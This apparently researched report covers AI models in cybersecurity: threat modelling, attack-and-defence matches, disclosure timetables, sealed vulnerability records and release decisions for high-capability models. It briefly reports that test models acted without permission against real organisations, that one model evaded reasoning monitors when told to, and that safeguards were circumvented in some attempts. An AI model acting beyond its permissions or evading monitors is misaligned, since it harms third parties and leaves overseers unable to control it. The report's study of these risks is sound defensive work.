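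The team also has to check which route the agent took, because an agent can reach the right goal through an unexpected flaw, as some of OpenAI's agents did on Linux. After the repair, the agent should repeat the original attack and then search freely for another. In the fictional clinic with five weaknesses, the repeated attack would confirm that the repaired permission blocks it, but only the free search could find the forgotten copy of the records on the test machine.

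Threat models also help people judge what an AI model finds. OpenAI and the security company Trail of Bits run Patch the Planet, a programme to repair open-source software. OpenAI says that Trail of Bits engineers check each finding against the open-source project's own threat model. For example, a crash that only an administrator can cause may not count as a vulnerability in a program that trusts its administrators. Without a threat model, neither the AI model nor the engineer can reliably classify such a crash.

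Tests like these need a system to attack, so a team that has only a design must rely on a list of plausible attack routes. Changing a diagram takes much less work than rebuilding a product, so the list can be very useful early on even if a third of it is wrong, provided that the team tests the important routes once the system exists.

### Whether AI is better at attack or defence

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues set AI agents to attack and defend at the same time in *Cybersecurity AI*, an October 2025 study that shares its main title with the paper on attack graphs. They ran 23 matches on Hack The Box's platform. In each match, two teams received identical vulnerable machines and had 15 minutes. Each team had one agent to attack the opponent's machine and another to protect its own. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.

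| Result | Share of the 46 teams |
|---|---|
| Broke into the opponent's machine | 28.3% |
| Patched at least one flaw | 54.3% |
| Patched a flaw and kept every service running | 23.9% |
| Also kept every intruder out | 15.2% |

Defenders seem to do much better than attackers if patching one flaw counts as success. Under the stricter definitions, defenders do slightly worse, but the differences are not statistically significant. This does not show that attack and defence are equally difficult, because the study had only 46 teams and would have needed about 150 to reliably detect a real difference between 28% and 15%.

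The conditions were also unequal, because defenders had administrator access to their own machines, as they would in a real company, while attackers started with only an address. The strictest definition credits a defender even if the attacker was too weak to get in. The most useful finding for repair is that only 11 of the 25 teams that patched a flaw kept every service running throughout. Some of the interruptions had other causes, such as an agent breaking the remote login. A company that lets an agent change its live systems could suffer an outage as damaging as a minor attack.

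*Beyond Success Rate* (July 2026) compares what extra spending achieves in attack and in defence. The attack test was Cybench, a set of 39 capture-the-flag challenges. In the defence test, agents had to search a company's security logs to answer 31 questions about two past intrusions.

Larger budgets clearly helped with the attacks. Claude Opus 4.8's solve rate rose by 18.8 percentage points when it could spend more than $0.80 on each challenge. In the log investigations, doubling the budget of DeepSeek v4 Flash, an open-weight model, raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9% of the available points. Agents often spent the extra money on more searches after they had missed the important clue.

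However, investigating an intrusion is only one part of defence. A defender who looks for routes before an attack does much the same work as an attacker, and should benefit from a larger budget in the same way. The investigation scores are also an unreliable measure of skill, because the questions have been public for years. Three of the models earned about half of the points without seeing the logs.

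### A threat model is also useful to an intruder

A detailed threat model records where the valuable data is, which barriers are weak and which routes the owner considers most dangerous. An intruder normally has to risk setting off an alarm to discover this. In the clinic, an intruder who knows only about the supplier's login has a 14% chance of reaching the patient records (0.2 × 0.72), compared with 40% for one who has read the threat model and knows both ways in.

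Keeping the whole document secret would prevent the people who maintain each part of a system from learning what they need to fix. Somebody also has to see how the parts combine, so a sensible solution is to divide the document according to what each reader needs.

| Part | Who should have it | What it should leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions and what counts as a vulnerability | Anyone who might report a flaw | Details of particular machines |
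| System diagram and ranked routes | The security team and the system's designers | Passwords, keys and working exploits |
| Individual repairs | The team responsible for that part | The rest of the route, unless the team needs it |
| Evidence from tested chains | The few people who must reproduce the problem | Anything they do not need to confirm the repair |

Makers of open-source software have good reason to publish the first part, because it helps outsiders avoid sending irrelevant reports. They can publish details of a chain after users have had time to install the fixes. Crossman and colleagues' paper on Auspex similarly illustrates the method with a generic cloud diagram and does not identify the bank's eight systems.

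Using AI for threat modelling creates more copies of sensitive information to protect. ThreatForest is designed for users who trust the model provider, because the provider's service processes the application's design. It also saves every intermediate result in a readable file, which helps reviewers find mistakes but would also show an intruder the attack routes and the reasoning behind them. An organisation should control access to these files, and to the accounts it uses for threat modelling, as strictly as access to the finished threat model.

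Keeping a threat model secret also protects a system less than it used to. GPT-6.2 Astra completed Zero Energy in every run without being given any description of an attack route. If an agent can work out the weaknesses in a day, hiding the threat model gains the owner little time, and it would be a serious mistake to delay repairs to keep the document secret.

### From findings to repairs

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview so they could find and repair flaws before similar models became widely available. According to Anthropic, many of the flaws the model found were ten or twenty years old, and the oldest had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. A threat model should therefore not treat old code as safe just because people have used and reviewed it for years.

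Finding the flaws was much quicker than fixing them. Vendors had patched hardly any by April. Most of the flaws that reviewers later checked were real, so false reports were not the main reason for the delay. Each real flaw needs a patch that does not break anything else, and users then have to install it.

OpenAI's run against Linux had the same problem on a larger scale. After ten days, 61 flaws had fixes, 43 had fixes in preparation, and 299 were being reported and discussed in public, according to Help Net Security. If these groups do not overlap, 545 of the 948 exploitable flaws had not yet reached any of these stages. OpenAI sent the most serious flaws first, as the Linux developers had suggested. Public discussion lets more people check a patch, but it also exposes flaws to attackers before most users have fixed them.

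Repairing 61 flaws out of 948 does little to stop an attacker who needs only one of them. If an attacker has an independent 0.5% chance of finding each flaw, the chance of finding at least one is 99.1% before the repairs and 98.8% afterwards. Maintainers would need to fix about 810 flaws to reduce it to 50%. The flaws are alternatives for the same step in a chain, so until maintainers have repaired most of them, users may gain more from blocking a different step. OpenAI therefore recommends sandboxes and other forms of isolation, which limit the damage even when an attacker exploits the kernel.

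False reports take up time that maintainers could spend on repairs. In the Linux run, OpenAI's agents could not reproduce 584 of the 2,308 flaws they had suspected. Some of these may be real, but if OpenAI had reported them all, checking them at an hour each would have taken one maintainer nearly 15 weeks of full-time work. OpenAI takes on much of this work itself by reviewing each report before sending it to the maintainers.

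*Introducing Patch the Planet* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes the output of models such as GPT-5.5-Cyber as a "firehose" that maintainers have to sort through. In the Patch the Planet programme, Trail of Bits engineers reproduce each finding, remove duplicates, reassess severity and often write the patch. Maintainers decide which patches to accept and when to publish details. In its first week, the programme found hundreds of bugs and produced 64 proposed code changes and 51 written reports across 19 projects. These figures measure activity rather than security, because maintainers may reject proposed changes.

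The programme also shows how much human work remains. Trail of Bits cleared the schedules of dozens of engineers for it and now offers selected projects a week of an engineer's time. Most open-source projects will not be selected, and those that are will have to deal with new findings after the week ends.

### Who should have access first

AI companies can give their strongest models to vetted defenders before anyone else, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing and OpenAI with GPT-5.5-Cyber. The main argument is that repairs take time. If everyone gets a model on the same day, an attacker can exploit a flaw as soon as the model finds it, while the software's developer still has to write a patch and get it to users.

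Vetting is also needed because a defender who wants to test an attack chain on their own system asks for the same help as an attacker. A filter that checks only the request can't tell them apart, so the company has to know who is asking and whether they own the system. Claude Fable 5's filters did distinguish fairly well between attacking a system and investigating an attack. In *Beyond Success Rate*, it refused all 117 attempts at the Cybench challenges but only 5 of 93 attempts at the log investigations. GPT-5.6 Sol refused about 91% of its Cybench attempts.

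One argument for wide access to these models is that restricted-access programmes leave out some defenders. Anthropic and OpenAI can vet large software makers, but they are unlikely to vet every clinic, school and volunteer maintainer. Restricting access also makes it harder for independent researchers to check the companies' claims.

Attackers can use open-weight models. AISI estimated in July 2026 that the leading ones were four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. *Beyond Success Rate* found that DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 86.4% of the Cybench challenges, compared with 94.1% for GPT-5.5. The gap was wider in the log investigations, where DeepSeek v4 Flash earned about 74% of the points, compared with 93.9% for Claude Opus 4.8. If this pattern holds on newer tests, having to rely on open-weight models is a bigger disadvantage for defenders than for attackers.

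AISI's range is wide enough to affect whether a head start works. Suppose a software maker needs one month to find the flaws, two months to fix them and two more for most users to install the patches. Many users will still be exposed if an open-weight model catches up after four months, but the maker will finish two months early if it takes seven. Partners who receive a model before its release have longer, and open-weight models may be further behind on long attacks than on the short tasks that AISI mostly uses. But attackers may steal access to the restricted model, which would shorten or end the head start.

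Early access makes most sense for the makers of widely used software. When Linux developers fix a flaw, every organisation that installs the update benefits, including those that could never join a vetted programme. But only a clinic, or someone working for it, can look for weaknesses in its own systems, such as an over-broad permission, a supplier's login or a forgotten copy of its records. A long delay in giving ordinary organisations access would therefore leave many of the routes into their networks untested. They can start without a restricted model, since ThreatForest produced its drafts with a publicly available one at an average cost of about $8.

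## Reporting offensive capability without publishing exploits

A detailed threat model is useful to an intruder, and so is a detailed account of how an AI model broke into a system. A report must give outsiders enough detail to check a company's claims about its model without giving attackers enough to repeat the attack.

The results that best rule out memorisation are the hardest for outsiders to check. Evaluators can safely publish a test on old, repaired flaws, but the model may have seen those flaws in training. Zero-days avoid this problem, but Carlini and colleagues couldn't describe most of those that Mythos Preview had found, because the software's makers had not fixed them.

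### Scores, old flaws and private tests

An evaluator can report how far a model got without explaining how to reproduce the attack. ExploitBench does this by scoring models on 16 abilities. Anthropic runs a similar internal test in which models attack about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects. Anthropic grades the worst crash on a scale from 1 (a basic crash) to 5 (control over what the program does next). Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once and never went higher, while Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten fully patched programs.

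These figures give attackers almost no help. They show readers that the model has gained a new ability and that it succeeded on only about one entry point in 700, a rate that a single impressive demonstration would not reveal. But readers don't learn which ten programs the model exploited or how reliably the exploits worked, and they have to trust Anthropic's grading.

Outsiders can check tests on patched flaws much more thoroughly than tests on unpatched ones, because anyone can rebuild the old version of a program and run another model on the same task. But tests on patched flaws cannot show whether a model would have found the flaw by itself, and memorisation can inflate the score.

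Evaluators keep some test sets private to prevent models from learning the answers. Examples include OpenAI's set of 20 recent V8 flaws and Irregular's FrontierCyber. Each FrontierCyber challenge sets a security objective on real software or hardware, with no planted flaw or prepared route. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the Easy, Medium and Hard challenges but left most of the Medium and Hard ones unsolved, and neither model solved an Elite one.

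Outsiders cannot judge how hard a "Hard" challenge is. Even Irregular may not know whether an unsolved challenge has a solution, since nobody planted one. But publishing the challenges would spoil the test and could point attackers to zero-days that the models found. An evaluator could instead release each challenge once vendors have fixed the flaws, and replace it with a new one.

### Disclosure deadlines

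Coordinated disclosure eventually makes a secret finding public. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026) sets out the company's usual timetable:

| Situation | What Anthropic aims to do |
|---|---|
| Ordinary flaw | Publish details after 90 days, or when a patch comes out if that is sooner |
| Maker close to a fix at 90 days | Allow up to 14 more days on request |
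| Patch available | Wait another 45 days before publishing full technical details |
| Critical flaw that attackers already use | Seek a fix or other protection within 7 days |
| No reply within 30 days | Bring in an outside coordinator and publish when the deadline passes |

OpenAI has no default deadline for disclosing vulnerabilities. According to its *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), the company expects AI models to find more bugs of greater complexity, which may take longer to fix. Having no deadline is easier on volunteer maintainers, but it gives outsiders no date by which they can expect to check a claim, and it puts less pressure on a software maker that is ignoring a serious flaw. OpenAI reserves the right to publish anyway, for example when it believes that publishing is in the public interest.

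Anthropic's 45-day wait gives users time to install the patch. Suppose a flaw affects a million machines, and every 15 days users patch half of those still vulnerable. Publishing the details immediately would expose all million machines, but waiting 45 days would reduce that to 125,000.

However, the patch is public throughout the wait, at least for open-source software, and AI models can turn patches into exploits. The wait therefore mainly protects users from attackers who cannot work out the exploit themselves. Better models make that group smaller, but honest readers still have to wait the full 45 days.

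### Sealed records

A cryptographic commitment lets a company prove later what it wrote earlier. The company describes the flaw in a document, runs the document through a hash function and publishes the resulting short string, called a hash. Nobody can feasibly create a different document with the same hash. Once the flaw is safe to discuss, the company releases the document, and any reader can recompute the hash and compare it with the published one.

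Carlini and colleagues did this in April and acknowledged that secrecy made some of their claims hard to verify. One fingerprint covers a flaw in an unnamed product that keeps cloud customers' systems apart. They promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maker.

By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had published 7,349 fingerprints on a public dashboard. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), readers see only the fingerprint and a date before the maintainers know about a flaw. After Anthropic reports the flaw, readers also see its status and severity ratings. The project's name appears only when the disclosure period ends.

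The sealed document contains the description, the steps to reproduce the flaw, the severity ratings made so far and a separate fingerprint of the proof of concept. The company therefore cannot quietly raise the original rating or substitute a better finding later. The document's length also helps keep it secret. If it contained only a product name and a rating, an outsider could fingerprint every likely combination until one matched.

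A match proves that the document has not changed since its fingerprint was published. It doesn't prove that the flaw is real, that a model found it, or that the model had little human help. A company could also publish fingerprints of a hundred guesses and reveal only the correct ones. Anthropic guards against this by never removing a fingerprint and by marking withdrawn entries, so readers can count them.

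The dates are weaker evidence because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the fingerprint was computed or first listed. To know how early Anthropic had a finding, a reader needs a copy of the ledger that someone outside the company saved at the time.

The dashboard also gives running totals, which are easy to misread:

- Claude models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2% as real, but Anthropic prioritises serious findings, so this rate may not hold for the rest.
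- A confirmed flaw may be one that the maintainers will never fix, for example because it falls outside the project's threat model.
- Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 flaws to maintainers. It sent 3,225 of them (63%) directly, without the outside firms' check.
- Maintainers had patched 629 of the disclosed flaws (12%). Anthropic considers patches a more reliable measure of impact than confirmed findings, though a slow one.

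The November update lowered three of the totals, mainly because Anthropic had discovered that many findings were duplicates. Anthropic deserves credit for the correction, but anyone who quoted the October totals overstated the results.

The security company VulnCheck criticised the dashboard when it was nearly three weeks old. Ten findings had passed the 90-day deadline without Anthropic revealing them, and another 168 would reach it within a month. By November Anthropic was listing dozens of flaws by name. VulnCheck also thinks that the disclosure policy contradicts itself, because Anthropic promises details as soon as a patch is out but also says it will hold back full technical details for 45 days afterwards. Both can be true if the first publication is only an outline, but Anthropic does not say so. Its deadlines can't reassure outsiders who don't know what it has to publish and when.

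### Confidential sharing and outside review

A company can show selected outsiders a capability that it cannot publish. Project Glasswing gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview, according to Quartz (2026), which they could test on their own software. Mozilla and the security company Palo Alto Networks publicly credited the model with finding far more flaws than their usual methods could have found. Their statements are better evidence than Anthropic's word alone, but the public learned only what the partners chose to reveal.

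At first the partners were also bound by confidentiality agreements, which Tech Brew reports they had requested themselves. Anthropic later loosened the agreements so partners could share important findings more widely. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that financial regulators had privately pressed for this because the programme excluded most of them.

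Sharing with a government body can produce more informative public results. AISI tests models with their safeguards off and publishes success rates, costs and known faults in its tests, as it did for Zero Energy. Readers still cannot inspect the network, but the results come from an organisation that did not make the model.

OpenAI shared the results of its run against Linux more narrowly. It showed outside specialists the ten apparently new techniques found in a sample of 166 exploits, but left the details out of its public report. The specialists recognised none of them, which supports the claim that the techniques are new but provides little evidence of how often the model succeeds or how much people helped.

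Answering those questions requires transcripts of the runs. Cheng and colleagues say Anthropic gave Lee and Brumley such transcripts for ExploitBench. A reviewer with a complete set can see whether someone gave the model a hint, whether it exploited the wrong flaw, and how many runs failed.

Reviewers can check a random sample instead of reading everything. In the early Linux run, 20 of the 200 claimed successes used the wrong flaw, and a random sample of 30 would include at least one of them about 97% of the time. If only four had been wrong, a sample of that size would miss all of them about half the time. A small sample can therefore expose a common problem but not rule out a rare one. The reviewers must also choose the sample themselves, since a company could pick its 30 cleanest runs.

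A company's summary can still omit outside findings. Socket points out that OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra presented the model as much better behaved than its predecessor but left out independent findings that undercut this claim. Those findings were in the longer system card. Reviewers should therefore be free to publish their own conclusions.

### What the main reports of 2026 disclosed

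| Report | Methods used | What stayed private |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | Crash levels, coordinated disclosure, fingerprints, sharing with partners | Details of more than 99% of the flaws |
| ExploitBench, May | Levels of ability, patched flaws, transcript review | Access to Mythos Preview |
| SCONE-bench, May | Past thefts, with the tasks and test software released openly | Access to Mythos Preview |
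| GPT-6 Astra, September | Public and private tests, expert assessment, coordinated disclosure | The private tasks and the names of some targets |
| OpenAI's Linux run, October | Counts by stage, coordinated disclosure, sharing with specialists | The new techniques and the model's name |

Anthropic released SCONE-bench openly while OpenAI withheld its techniques, and both decisions are defensible. Thieves had already carried out the 12 attacks in SCONE-bench, and its problems come from an existing dataset of such attacks, so publishing them again gives thieves little help. The test software could help someone attack other contracts, but it also lets developers test their own contracts before putting money in them.

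A new exploitation technique is different because it may work with many flaws. Patching one flaw leaves the technique usable with others, so defenders may need a new mitigation, which usually takes much longer to build than a patch. If OpenAI published its ten techniques, an attacker who already had an unpatched Linux flaw might be able to use them immediately.

### How much to publish

Independent researchers cannot repeat a result they know only in outline, and secrecy adds to distrust of companies' claims. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* says the Linux report reads like "guerilla marketing", partly because OpenAI does not name the model.

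People who design mitigations also need to know which techniques get past the existing ones, and not all of these people work for companies in a partner programme. Carlini and colleagues recall that when developers first used fuzzers on a large scale, people worried that attackers would benefit. Attackers did benefit, but fuzzers are now an essential defensive tool, which they could not have become if their inventors had kept them secret.

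The main argument for restraint is that a company can publish an exploit later but cannot take it back once thousands of people have copied it. Published details may also become more dangerous as models improve. OpenAI expects that within a few years even less capable models may be able to write exploits once somebody discloses a flaw. A description that only an expert could use today might then be enough for a beginner using such a model.

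The arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly concern different information. The case for restraint is very strong for unpatched flaws and for techniques that no mitigation stops. It is much weaker for patched flaws, because attackers can study the patch. It hardly applies to the number of failed attempts, the cost, the protections that were enabled, or the help that people gave. Outsiders need all of these details to judge a claim, and attackers don't need them to break into a computer. Naming the model used in the Linux case would not have helped anyone exploit Linux either.

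OpenAI could also give its techniques to the developers of Linux's mitigations first, then publish the techniques once a mitigation is widely used. This would not satisfy everyone who distrusts the company, but it would address the most practical objection to secrecy.

### A checklist for a sound report

Companies often report striking results without the figures needed to interpret them. Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning. They do not say how many engineers tried this or how many failed. The model would give beginners an alarming ability if two out of three engineers succeeded, whereas two out of 200 would still matter, but much less.

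The table applies nine questions to an invented announcement in which a company claims its new model "took over a corporate network in 80% of tests".

| Item | What a report should state | What the invented company did |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | The targets, how it chose them and where the model started | Used one simulated network that it built itself, and started the model inside |
| Attempts | Every run, including failures, and the reason for excluding any | Made 40 runs but counted only 10, because the model "gave up early" in the other 30 |
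| Budget | The limit on tokens, time or money per run | Spent $300 per run |
| Human help | Every message or hint after the start | Gave a hint in three of the eight successful runs |
| Mitigations | Which protections were on | Turned on protection for half of the machines |
| Safeguards | Whether refusals and filters were on | Turned them off |
| Active defenders | Whether anyone tried to stop the attack | Had none |
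| Who ran it | The organisation and its interest in the result | Ran the test itself |
| Who checked it | What reviewers saw and who selected it | Gave an outside firm the transcripts of the eight successes |

The result depends most on which attempts are counted. A company can reasonably exclude a run that was ended by a power cut, because the model didn't cause it. But the model itself gave up early in 30 runs, so those are failures and the success rate is 8 out of 40, or 20%. The model succeeded without a hint in only five of the 40 runs, or 12.5%, with a 95% interval of about 5% to 26%. The three runs with hints might have succeeded anyway, so the rate without help could be as high as 20%, but nothing supports the claim of 80%.

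The correction also raises the estimated cost of a successful attack. All 40 runs together cost $12,000, or $2,400 for each success without help, compared with the $375 estimate from dividing $300 per run by 80%. An attack at $2,400 is still cheap for a criminal, so the correction does not mean the model is harmless.

The outside review could not have caught the main problem, because the firm saw only the successful runs. The firm could confirm that eight runs reached the goal and that three included hints, but it would have needed a complete list of runs to find the 30 missing failures.

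An honest version of the announcement would take two sentences: *With its safeguards off and $300 per run, the model took over a partly protected network that nobody was defending in 8 of 40 runs, and three of those successes came after a hint. It started inside the network, which we designed ourselves.* These sentences reveal no exploit, technique or product name, but they let readers compare the result with others. The model's success rate against a defended company is still unknown, and measuring it would require a different test.

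### From test results to release decisions

OpenAI uses two levels of capability, High and Critical, to connect its test results to decisions. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an essay on the 2025 revision of the company's safety rules, quotes the definition of High, the lower level. A model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyber operations. It could do this by automating either whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of flaws useful in real operations. A model reaches Critical if it can attack many hardened systems on its own.

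The levels determine when safeguards must be ready. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before the company deploys a High model. A Critical model also needs them during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. Development can be risky too. In July 2026, models under test acted without permission against real organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) and OpenAI both described pausing some work and tightening controls afterwards.

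The essay objects that the High level is vague and requires automation, although a model could make human attackers far more effective before it automated anything. This is a good objection, because testing a model working alone cannot measure uplift. OpenAI's later description of High partly answers it by including models that "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial systems. But nobody has specified how much assistance is meaningful, so two evaluators could draw different conclusions from the same uplift trial.

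OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. OpenAI acted before it had proof, which is sensible when proof might take weeks and the model is already running inside the company. On 1 September, it designated Astra as Critical, the first model to receive that rating.

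The decision drew on both the perfect ExploitBench score and tests in which OpenAI's experts set Astra to work on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, Astra built a complete chain that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web page. In the operating system, it combined several new flaws to give an ordinary user administrator rights. These results are directly relevant to whether Astra can build chains, but OpenAI does not name either product or give the number of attempts.

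Outsiders therefore cannot confirm that Astra meets the definition, which refers to "many" hardened systems. Astra left most of Irregular's harder challenges unsolved, which suggests that its abilities were still uneven. OpenAI was probably right to choose the higher level anyway, because underrating a model could lead it to release the model with safeguards that are too weak, which is worse than delaying a product and annoying some customers.

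A Critical rating does not prevent a release. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, initially limiting advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. The rating measures what Astra can do with access that ordinary users lack, but the release decision depends on what those users can get it to do despite the safeguards. An internal group of safety leaders reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation, but OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and does not need outside approval.

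The safeguards therefore need as much scrutiny as the capability. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its cyber restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If each attempt against Astra had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed is 59%. This is not an estimate of the actual risk, because real attempts are not independent, and separate filters and account checks may stop a request that the model accepts. But it shows why reports need to give the same details for a refusal rate as for an attack rate, including how many tries the attacker gets.

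OpenAI also monitors the model's written reasoning for signs of unauthorised actions, but it admits that this monitoring has become less reliable. When researchers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that stricter safeguards may also interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security.

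In April, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release, partly because the model could build complete attack chains. A few verified chains were enough to justify this caution, even without a reliable success rate.

Anthropic does need comparative results to decide how long to keep such a restriction, because it works only until attackers can get an equally capable model. GPT-5.5 soon matched the April version of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones but remained far behind on ExploitBench. The restriction therefore seems to have delayed attackers longer in getting browser exploits than in getting a model that could move through a weakly defended network.
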